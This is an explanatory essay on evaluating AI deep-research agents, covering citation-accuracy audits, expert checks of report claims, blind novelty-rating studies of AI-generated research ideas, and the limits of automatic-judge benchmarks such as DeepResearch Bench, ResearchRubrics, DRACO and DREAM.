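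*DeepTRACE*, an audit by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tested commercial products as they were publicly available on August 27, 2025. The researchers asked each product 303 questions, 135 of them from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it, as judged by a language model.

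Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy. If four of an answer's seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. A statement is unsupported if none of the listed sources supports it, even those it doesn't cite. The judge first set aside statements irrelevant to the question.

| Product, August 2025 | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citation accuracy |
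|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The figures for individual products may be unreliable. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, but its results table gives a figure ten points higher. Perplexity's two numbers are also hard to reconcile, because an accurate citation means that its statement has a supporting source. Both could be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had set aside as irrelevant. When two people repeated 100 of the support checks, their answers agreed only moderately with the judge's (correlation 0.62).

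Other audits give much higher scores. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rules. For example, Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they failed any claim that the source left uncertain. Comparing products within one audit is therefore safer than comparing them across several.

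These percentages measure whether claims match their cited sources, not whether the claims are true, so a true statement with the wrong citation fails and a false statement copied accurately from a bad source passes. To find out whether a claim is true, someone has to check more than the cited source.

### Specialist checks of commercial reports

Doctors have made some of these checks. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical uses, describes a 2025 study in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a literature review in dermatology. OpenAI's agent had the most reliable references, with about 95% identifiable and about 70% correct in every detail. For Google's and Perplexity's agents, 47% to 50% of references had invented authors or titles. Even in the OpenAI review, more than half of the cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy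 or misrepresented the source.

In an earlier test, some of the review's authors had agents write about what the eye can reveal about diseases elsewhere in the body. The drafts mentioned trials that never took place and made incorrect statements about regulatory approval. The authors, who work in this field, caught these errors but thought they would look harmless to a non-expert. Results also vary by task. Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's agent produce a table of recent findings on cancer immunotherapy, checked every entry against the original papers, and found no mistakes.

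In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check across five fields, including public health and environmental engineering. They recruited PhD students who had published in their specialty and asked them to write research questions about it. OpenAI's agent, Google's agent and an open-source agent answered the questions, using models from 2025. Each student then chose one report from each agent and checked about 40 claims per report against the wider literature, not just the cited sources. A sentence failed if any part of it was wrong or inconclusive.

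The final test set had 621 claims from 15 reports. The researchers had deliberately introduced an error into each of 120 claims, and 27.0% of the other 501 failed. Huang and colleagues had favoured claims that were important and likely to be wrong, so the failure rate for whole reports is probably lower, but those are also the claims a reader would most want to rely on.

### How often the experts are wrong

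Huang and colleagues also used the planted errors to test the specialists. The test set included 143 claims with known answers, the 120 altered ones and 23 sound ones. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they did not know which claims these were. Working alone, they judged only 60.8% (87 of 143) correctly, while rejecting every claim would have scored 84%.

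The specialists had published in the relevant fields and had written the questions the reports addressed, but they still made 56 mistakes when checking the claims. Even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound claims, they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

Specialists did much better when they could see an AI verifier's verdict and evidence and decide whether to change their answer. After three such rounds, with a stronger verifier each time, they were right on 90.9% of the test claims. In the first round, they corrected their answers on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the verifier was right. They kept their correct answers on 19 of the 23 claims where the verifier was wrong, but corrected none of the 16 where both had been wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the same claims again.

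Mistakes like these could make the Kosmos score too high or too low. Suppose its evaluators accepted every true statement but also 28% of the false ones, about the minimum rate at which Huang's specialists missed planted errors. Then a score of 79.4% would mean that about 71% of the statements were true. If they also rejected one in ten true statements, about 83% would be true. Nobody has measured the Kosmos evaluators' error rates, and reproducing an analysis is a different task from searching the literature.

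Adding more experts takes a lot of time and may not help much. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate. The whole project took over 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking the 109 claim and source pairs in an average OpenAI report from 2025 would take more than a working week.

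### What a perfect score leaves open

Evaluators in the Kosmos audit did not have to say whether anyone had published a statement before, so a report that copied ten facts from a textbook and cited them properly would score 100%. Edison asked academic collaborators about novelty separately.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of importance. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that their audit does not show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce interesting results. They add that Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret. An evaluator can reproduce such a measure exactly without learning whether it matters.

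Omissions are harder to see because auditors sample from the sentences in a report. If the agent left out the one large trial that found no benefit from slowing turbines, every remaining sentence could be accurate. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues gives some idea of how common one-sided reports are. On 168 debate questions, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5 deep research and 94.8% of those from Copilot gave points on only one side. Many of the questions encouraged this by asking why a particular position was right. An agent may also leave out a study because its search tools missed it.

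A literature check can count a new insight as an error. Under the rules Huang and colleagues used, a claim passes only if the evidence is sufficient to guarantee it. If Swanson had stated as fact in 1986 that fish oil helps people with Raynaud's syndrome, the claim would have been rated "inconclusive" and failed. An agent that repeated only the published findings behind it would have passed.

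## Experts rating the novelty of ideas

Accuracy audits don't measure novelty, so researchers have also asked experts to rate how new an idea seems. Rating an idea takes far less time than testing it, and experts can do it before anyone knows whether the idea works. In most of these studies, experts rate short research proposals or single hypotheses rather than full reports.

### A blind comparison in 2024

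*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early large study in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It recruited 104 researchers in the field. Forty-nine of them each proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or mathematics. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, generated ideas on the same topics. Then 79 of the researchers, including 24 who had written proposals, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced them.

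Writing style could have revealed which proposals came from AI, so a language model rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small test, experts then identified the AI proposals 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. When one of the researchers running the study picked the best AI ideas by hand, the average rose to 5.81. Both differences from the human score were statistically significant, while feasibility scores were about the same.

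The human writers may not have submitted their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a ranking step selected the best. The study therefore compared the agent's top-ranked ideas from a large batch with a fairly typical idea from each person.

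Reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers of full papers at two AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. Averages over many ideas can still show a real difference when individual scores are this noisy, but one reviewer's score is weak evidence about one idea. If novelty scores follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea only about 62% of the time.

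### When researchers carried out the ideas

Two of the reviewers' scores, for excitement and expected effectiveness, were partly guesses about how a project would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked these guesses in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, 24 of whom received an AI idea and 19 a human one. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

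| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the human lead afterwards was not statistically significant on any measure when each idea counted once. The study therefore shows that the early scores overstated the quality of the AI ideas, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

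Effectiveness ratings fell because reviewers had often assumed before the experiments that a method would work, and afterwards they could see whether it did. They also noticed weaknesses that weren't apparent in the proposals, such as high computing costs or a missing comparison with existing methods. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. This made the finished work less impressive, but the AI ideas' ratings still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

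The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment does not change which papers already exist. Stricter reviewing cannot explain it, since it would have lowered the scores of the human ideas too. Perhaps disappointing results led reviewers to score everything lower. Novelty scores were already correlated with overall scores in the 2024 study (correlation 0.73).

The proposals may also have sounded newer than the methods were. One AI proposal in the first study had a step called "Constellation Formation", and a reviewer could not tell how to do the calculation it required. A step like that may look quite ordinary once someone has coded it. Whatever the cause, the original novelty score must have partly reflected something other than novelty.

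Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far out of date, and both studies covered only prompting methods, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Reviewers' responses to untested proposals are less likely to have changed.

### Scientists rating hypotheses about their own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger study in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They then asked the researchers who wrote these preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had generated about the same research questions.

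From each preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the puzzle the authors set out to solve, their hypotheses, and some factual background. One puzzle was why borrowers repay more reliably when they take loans as a group and are liable for one another. The human hypothesis was that members watch and pressure each other. The 26 models in the study received only the background and the puzzle, and had to propose their own explanations.

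This test works only if the background does not reveal the authors' answer. To check for this, Bao and colleagues used embeddings, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that software can measure how close they are in meaning. They had a model reword 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each and found that a similarity threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the rewordings. They then discarded any background or puzzle containing a sentence whose similarity to the authors' hypotheses exceeded this threshold.

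The filter covered only the text in the prompt. Two of the 26 models were deep research agents, OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, which could have found the preprints online. Some preprints might also have been in the other models' training data. Bao and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out arXiv, a large preprint server whose papers are common in training data. They also found no real matches when they compared 8,000 of their preprints with a sample from one public training dataset, but they could not check the secret training data of commercial models.

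Five of the other 24 models were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, which generate intermediate working before they answer. The remaining 19, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered directly. These models date from about 2024 and 2025, so the results apply to systems several generations behind today's best.

Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The author rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability that it was true, and said how likely they would be to study it. Unlike the reviewers in the 2024 study, the authors knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of those supplied the 25,139 valid sets of ratings.

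That is a response rate of about 6%. The scientists who took part resembled the others in age, publications, citations and past use of AI. They may still have felt more strongly about AI, for or against, than those who ignored the email.

### Similar ideas and few null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses for each preprint and found that those from the 19 models that answered directly were more alike than those from any other group. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but the data could not show whether it was as wide as the range of human ideas.

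Newer models still produce certain kinds of idea more often than published papers do. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of 11,683 published papers, they gave the models the titles and abstracts of several earlier papers that had probably inspired it and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the generated ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers.

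The prompt may have encouraged the models to connect separate lines of research, because it told them to look for gaps across the papers they received. Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome in the same way, so this approach can lead to real discoveries. But a model that uses it about half the time will miss other kinds of idea.

Someone who rates ideas one at a time is unlikely to notice that Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were much narrower as a set than those in the human papers, because a single idea from the model could look as specific as a human one. An automatic annotator scored ideas from 0 to 3 on whether they identified a precise mechanism or obstacle. The model's ideas averaged 2.60, and those in the human papers averaged 2.56.

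The models in the larger study also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, difference or relationship. An example is "Slowing wind turbines makes no difference to the size of bat populations", which could be a new insight if it were true and nobody had shown it. Human authors did not propose null hypotheses often, but all 26 models, including the deep research agents, proposed them even less often.

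Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn this from the literature, because scientists are much more likely to publish positive results. The set-up may also have contributed. The prompt asked for "publishable" hypotheses, which could steer a model away from null results for the same reason. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so the researchers may already have known they had found no effect.

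The same team looked for null claims in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of papers with no null claims had been falling, but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The team attributes the change to language models, although the timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

### Why scientists may pass over a new idea

Bao and colleagues found that the scientists were more willing to study hypotheses that resembled their own, even among hypotheses that the same scientist had rated equally novel, feasible and probable. The scientists also rated hypotheses like their own as more likely to be true but less novel. Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than vanity, since the scientists had often just tested their own hypothesis and knew the result.

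Scientists' willingness to study a hypothesis depended more on how probable they thought it was than on how novel they thought it was. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to study it was 0.31 points higher on average, with the other ratings held constant. An extra point for novelty added 0.12, about the same as an extra point for feasibility.

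This is a sensible way to choose a project, particularly in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive. But scientists who do so will tend to pass over surprising ideas, including some that would have proved true and important. An overall rating or a decision to adopt an idea is therefore a poor substitute for a separate judgement of novelty.

Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI hypotheses, especially in social science, but did not rate them less novel or less probable. Social scientists of all ranks gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues think this may be because their fields have competing interpretations and less consensus for a model to imitate.

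### Whether software can replace the raters

Expert time is expensive, so many developers use automatic judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent the same instructions they gave the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. At 0.35, one set of ratings accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. The judges scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, while the scientists often used the extremes.

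In a second test, Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which a scientist had preferred one to the other, and checked how often a judge agreed with the scientist. Some judges scored each hypothesis separately, and the one with the higher score counted as their choice. The researchers also asked the judges directly which of the two was more novel.

| Judge | Agreement on novelty, scored separately | Agreement on novelty, asked to compare |
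|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini deep research | 43% | 61% |

The scores in the first column are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The judges often gave both hypotheses similar scores, and an exact tie cannot match the scientist's choice, so a result below 50% does not mean that they tended to rate the less novel hypothesis higher. Asking the judges to compare the hypotheses directly avoids ties, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

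As a human benchmark, Bao and colleagues used peer reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The deep research agent's best result was also 61%, but the comparison is rough because the conference reviewers scored whole papers, mostly in computer science, rather than the novelty of single hypotheses.

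Bao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on the scientists' ratings. A version trained only on biology matched biologists' novelty choices 69% of the time, and a version trained on all fields matched scientists' choices 62% to 63% of the time in each field. This could help a developer discard weak ideas before an expert sees them. But the model learned to predict which hypothesis a scientist would call novel, and the training prompt included that scientist's own hypotheses. The ratings did not record whether anyone had published the idea, so the model could not learn that from them.

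An automatic judge may also favour work that AI helped to produce. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 research proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for overall quality, but GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals higher. Teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so differences between the questions may have affected the scores.

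### Ratings from Kosmos's collaborators

Experts also judged the novelty of Kosmos's findings, but with far fewer safeguards. Seven academic groups that had collaborated on the project reviewed the system's reports and described its valuable findings as having "moderate to complete novelty". They estimated that the findings from a 20-cycle run would have taken them an average of 6.14 months.

The groups knew they were rating Kosmos and had no human reports to compare it with. Mitchener and colleagues list the scientists who evaluated its output as co-authors. This doesn't mean the ratings were dishonest, but the raters had supplied data for the project and would share credit for its success, so they had reasons to see the results favourably.

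The questionnaire also limited the novelty rating to findings that the groups considered valuable or significant. It asked them to pick out these findings and then rate "those findings that you chose" on a four-step scale, from a restatement of known information to a completely novel insight. If a report contained 17 well-known findings and three that looked new, a group could choose those three and give the highest rating, regardless of the other 17. The result therefore shows that experts saw something new in what they selected, but not how much of a typical report is new.

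The time estimate has a different problem. Mitchener and colleagues also calculated the time from the number of tasks, allowing 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for an analysis. For an average run, 1,500 papers would take 375 hours and 166 analyses would take 332 hours, for a total of 707 hours, or about 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. This calculation counts all the work, including analyses that led nowhere and papers an expert would have known to skip.

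The groups' own figure of 6.14 months avoids that problem because they estimated how long it would take to reach similar findings. But it is based on only seven answers, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about four to eight and a half months. Neither figure measures novelty, because a laboratory might need six months to reproduce a result that another has already published.

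### What raters compare an idea with

A rater who has not searched the literature can only compare an idea with what they remember. If they don't recognise it, that is stronger evidence that the idea is new when they would probably have known about an earlier paper containing it.

Suppose that half the ideas in a batch are already in the literature. A rater recognises an old idea with probability r, and never mistakes a new idea for an old one. When the rater does not recognise an idea, the probability that it is really new is

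0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5·(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 80%, the probability rises from 50% to 83%. If r is 30%, it rises to only 59%, so the expert's opinion adds little.

Experts may find it especially hard to tell when a language model's idea is not new. The model has trained on papers from many fields, so it can suggest to a specialist in one field an idea that is already familiar in another. It can also describe an old method in new words. When experts have searched for the sources of AI-generated ideas, they have found that some of the ideas were copies of existing work.

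The reviewers in the 2024 study did some checking of this kind. They spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. Those links are more useful than the scores because anyone can follow them to check whether the earlier paper contains the idea.

Bao and colleagues' instructions defined novelty relative to the background that the model had received, not to the literature. A hypothesis that merely rephrased the background was to get the lowest score, and one that stood out from it by following an unconventional line of reasoning was to get the highest. A hypothesis from a well-known textbook could therefore score well if the background did not mention it.

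Experts can also underrate the novelty of an idea. Scientists gave lower novelty ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own, so if a model independently reached a scientist's new and correct hypothesis, that scientist would tend to rate it as less novel.

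## Benchmarks and automatic judges of research reports

Audits and ratings take a lot of expert time, so developers usually use benchmarks to compare agents. A report benchmark gives every agent the same research questions and uses an automatic judge to score the reports. Benchmark builders have mostly chosen to reward coverage, sound reasoning and accurate citation rather than novelty.

### How to build a report benchmark

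Benchmark builders first need realistic tasks. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 topics. Experts then wrote 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, with roughly the same mix of topics.

The builders also need something to score the reports against, which can be a rubric, a reference report or both. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scores the agent's report and a reference report on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tend to give high marks to everything when they see one report at a time. The final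 score is

100 × (agent's points) / (agent's points + reference's points),

so 50 means that the judge found the two reports equally good.

Google's deep research agent, as of April 2025, wrote the reference reports. It also came first in the original results, scoring 48.9 to OpenAI's 47.0. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, worry that this approach is circular because language models supply both the criteria and the reference reports.

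Finally, the builders compare the judge with people. Du and colleagues had three experts score four agents' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. The judge agreed with the experts' average preference between two reports 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.4% of the time. This does not show that the judge is better than an expert, because it was compared with an average of three opinions, which is steadier than a single one. The experts scored only the same four qualities and overall performance, so the comparison does not show whether the judge can recognise a new finding.

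### Why a rubric misses an unexpected finding

Many benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics, calculate a weighted rubric score the same way as DR Tulu's training. They add up the points a report earns, subtract penalties for faults, and divide the result by the maximum score. In ResearchRubrics, the weights range from −5 to 5.

Suppose a specialist lists ten equally weighted points that a report on wind turbines and bats should cover. Report A restates eight of them and scores 80%. Report B covers only six, but it also reanalyses published carcass counts and shows that slowing turbines protects migrating bats and does little for resident ones. Even if this finding is true, important and unknown to bat specialists, Report B scores 60%, the same as if the finding were trivial, because none of the ten points mentions it.

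Report B could even lose points for the finding. Rubrics often penalize claims without a supporting source, and no published source can fully support a new claim. If the judge applied such a penalty with a weight of −1, Report B's score would drop to 50%.

The builders could add an eleventh criterion, "contains a true and important finding that is not on this list", with weight w. Report B would then score (6 + w)/(10 + w) and Report A 8/(10 + w), so Report B would win if w were more than 2. But the judge would have to decide whether the finding was true, important and new, and automatic judges have agreed only weakly with scientists about novelty. An agent could also win the points by making up a convincing finding.

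In *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks inside companies, a judge checks each report against a prepared list of correct insights. Agents can report only a few more insights than the list contains. The builders allow these extras because the list may be incomplete, but they concede that the cap "limits our ability to reward legitimate novel insight discovery".

The choice of tasks can also give agents little chance to find anything new. For *DRACO*, Perplexity kept only tasks where several experts would agree on what makes a good answer. This makes the scoring fairer but tends to exclude questions experts still disagree about, where a new finding might be most useful.

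### What the main benchmarks reward

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had people write all 2,593 criteria for their 101 questions, which took more than 2,800 hours. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or technology and knew their subjects, but were not necessarily specialists in them. For a question about whether social media has been good for society, a report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of life and loses 4 for making sweeping statements about mental health without citations.

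In 2025, Google's agent scored 67.7% on this benchmark, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. These scores include half marks for criteria that a report partly met, which lowered the judges' agreement with human graders. Sharma and colleagues measured this agreement using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 to 0.76 when the judges could only pass or fail a report on each criterion, but 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give half marks. Without half marks, Google's agent scored 61.5%.

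They also had a language model rewrite the criteria with more detail and examples, and agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks where a language model writes the criteria, although rewriting existing criteria is a different task from writing new ones.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Experts wrote 100 questions, many of which require current information. GPT-5 then drafted a checklist for each question, and experts corrected the checklists. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, score each report, and the benchmark averages their scores. When Wang and colleagues asked a judge only for a rating from 0 to 10, it agreed with people less than 60% of the time. After judging a report good overall, the judges often stopped checking it for mistakes. Asking narrower questions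 raised agreement to between 82% and 100%, depending on which aspect of the report was being judged.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 criteria to all 50 of its tasks, so that scores on different topics are easier to compare. A panel of experts based the criteria on 80 existing standards for professional and scientific reports. When five language models used these criteria, their scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with experts' scores, slightly below the 0.64 they achieved when asked only for an overall judgement. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the models also received a specialist's notes on what a good report on each question should contain. Two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

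The notes in DEER made the judges more reliable by specifying what to look for. Nobody can write such a note for an unexpected finding, so DEER's best-performing method is of little help in judging new insights.

Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote DRACO's criteria with help from a language model. Each task has about 39 criteria, and roughly half of them check particular facts. The specialist had to revise a task if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, which happened about 45% of the time. DeepResearchEval, another benchmark from 2026, relies less on people because software generates its tasks and an agent helps evaluate the reports.

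| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Judge's agreement with people | Recent top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | A language model | 71% of pairs (68% between experts) | 57.0, April 2026 |
| ResearchRubrics | People familiar with each subject | F1 of 0.72 to 0.76, without half marks | 67.7%, 2025 |
| LiveResearchBench | GPT-5, with corrections by experts | 82% to 100%, depending on the quality judged | 73.7, 2025 |
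| DEER | Experts | Correlation of 0.75 (0.81 between experts) | 6.67 out of 10, March 2026 |
| DRACO | Specialists, with help from a language model | Perplexity chose the judge after an internal study | 86.4%, June 2026 |

The top scores are not comparable across benchmarks. A 57 on DeepResearch Bench, for example, means a report earned about a third more points than the reference from April 2025. The top system on DEER was GPT-5 with reasoning and web search, which is not a deep research product, slightly ahead of OpenAI's agent at 6.49.

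### How much depends on the judge

Scores on a single benchmark can vary widely with the judge. Perplexity had three language models grade the same DRACO reports. Its own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Perplexity describes the ranking as stable, and its own agent came first every time, but the order below it changed. Claude Opus 4.5 with search tools was five points behind OpenAI's o3 agent when Gemini judged, but nine points ahead when Claude Sonnet judged. Replacing Gemini with Claude Sonnet added 12 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score and 10 to Claude Opus 4.6's, but it added only two to the score of Google's agent and took three from that of OpenAI's. Claude Sonnet may give higher scores to the writing style of related models, but their reports could also have a real strength that Gemini's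 scores didn't reflect.

In June 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's *DRACO* leaderboard was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 80.4% in Anthropic's test but 58.8% in one by OpenRouter, which used a Gemini model as the judge. The choice of judge may explain part of that gap, as may differences in the search tools or the amount of computation.

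A benchmark can also lose its judge when a company withdraws the model. In April 2026, the *DeepResearch Bench* project page announced that Google would withdraw Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's judge, that June. The builders planned to choose a new judge and start a separate leaderboard, because the old judge's scores would not be comparable with the new one's.

### What an "insight" score measures

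DeepResearch Bench gives a separate score for insight, which Du and colleagues define as how well a report "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights". The definition does not require an insight to be new, and the judge does not search for earlier work. A report could score well by clearly explaining why turbines kill bats, even if the whole explanation came from a review article.

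Later papers can make the insight score seem to measure more than it does. *O-Researcher* (2026), a paper on training an open deep research model, describes the score as covering "analysis, novelty, and depth", but the word "novelty" does not appear in the original definition. A reader who learns of the benchmark from such a paper could easily take a high score as evidence of new findings.

The insight score may measure much the same thing as the comprehensiveness score. Across the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested, the two average scores have a correlation of 0.99. Better systems may be better at both, or the judge may base both scores on one overall assessment of each report.

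Wang and colleagues separated the two more successfully. Their judges compare each report with one by Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on GPT-5, and rate both on five aspects of analysis, including whether the report traces causes step by step, weighs trade-offs and criticises its evidence. Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score of the 17 systems, 89.3, but did only about as well on depth as Open Deep Research. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the systems are "deep searchers, not deep researchers".

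This kind of depth is valuable, and the judges agreed with people about it 92.5% of the time. But it is different from novelty, since a good textbook chapter would do well on all five aspects.

An insight score has one advantage over a fixed rubric because it can credit a finding that is not on a list of expected facts, such as Report B's finding about migrating bats. But the judge can credit a finding without knowing whether it is true or new, so a familiar or false finding can raise the score just as much if the judge finds it persuasive.

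### The mirage of synthesis

In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) use the name "Mirage of Synthesis" for the way fluent writing and accurate citations can hide factual and logical faults. In three experiments, they made reports worse in known ways and checked whether the scores fell, using DeepResearch Bench's scoring methods for comparison.

The first experiment tested how outdated information affects a report's scores. For each of 20 questions on fast-changing subjects, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, the researchers generated reports with information up to December 2025, January 2025 or January 2024. The comprehensiveness score barely changed when the cutoff moved from December 2025 to January 2025, going from 50.02 to 50.04. The insight score fell only slightly as the information aged, from 50.54 to 48.78.

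In the second experiment, the researchers generated sound reports on ten complex questions, along with equally smooth versions that contained circular arguments or unsupported claims. The flawed reports scored only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound ones.

The third experiment tested false claims with good citations. The researchers prepared 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false but plausible, and gave each claim a source that supported it. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. The citation score stayed the same even when every claim was false, because the judge checked only whether each source supported its claim.

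Ben Avraham and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, think the judge should have the same tools as the agent it is judging. In their system, DREAM, an agent researches the question and lists key facts the report should contain. For the TikTok question, DREAM's criteria included whether the report gave the current deadline, January 23, 2026, while DeepResearch Bench's included whether it named the law behind a possible ban, which an outdated report could also do. DREAM's agent also plans how to check the report's reasoning against outside sources, and a separate component searches for evidence for or against individual claims.

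DREAM's scores fell much further in all three experiments. Its coverage score was 79 for the current reports, 45 for those that stopped at January 2025, and 22 for those that stopped a year earlier. Its reasoning score fell by about 40% for the flawed reports, and its factuality score fell steadily as the researchers added false claims.

The researchers designed these small experiments to expose the faults that DREAM looks for, and tested only one rival benchmark. The experiments show that a report can keep a good score despite serious faults, but not how often agents produce such reports. Real faults may also be subtler than planted ones, and therefore harder for DREAM to find.

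None of DREAM's six measures covers novelty. Its coverage score depends on facts that an agent can already find online, so it misses new findings, as a fixed rubric does. Its factuality check could also reject a new finding, as the literature checks in expert audits can.

### What coverage scores are useful for

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that coverage and sound reasoning have to come before novelty. If a report misses the main trials on bats or draws the wrong conclusion from them, a reader has little reason to trust any new finding it contains. A benchmark can also measure coverage and reasoning without waiting years to learn which ideas were right.

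Automatic scoring is also cheap. Du and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 30 to 60 minutes to review a report thoroughly, so the 600 reviews in their human study would take 300 to 600 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro could judge the same 200 reports for $26, or about $0.13 each. Automatic scores are also fairly consistent. When Perplexity had the same judge grade its DRACO reports five times, the average scores typically varied by less than half a point.

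Repeatability is a strong reason to use benchmarks to choose between agents or to check whether an update has made one worse. But a repeatable score can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. A report can also get full marks without making any new claims, so a rising score is not evidence that agents are making more discoveries.

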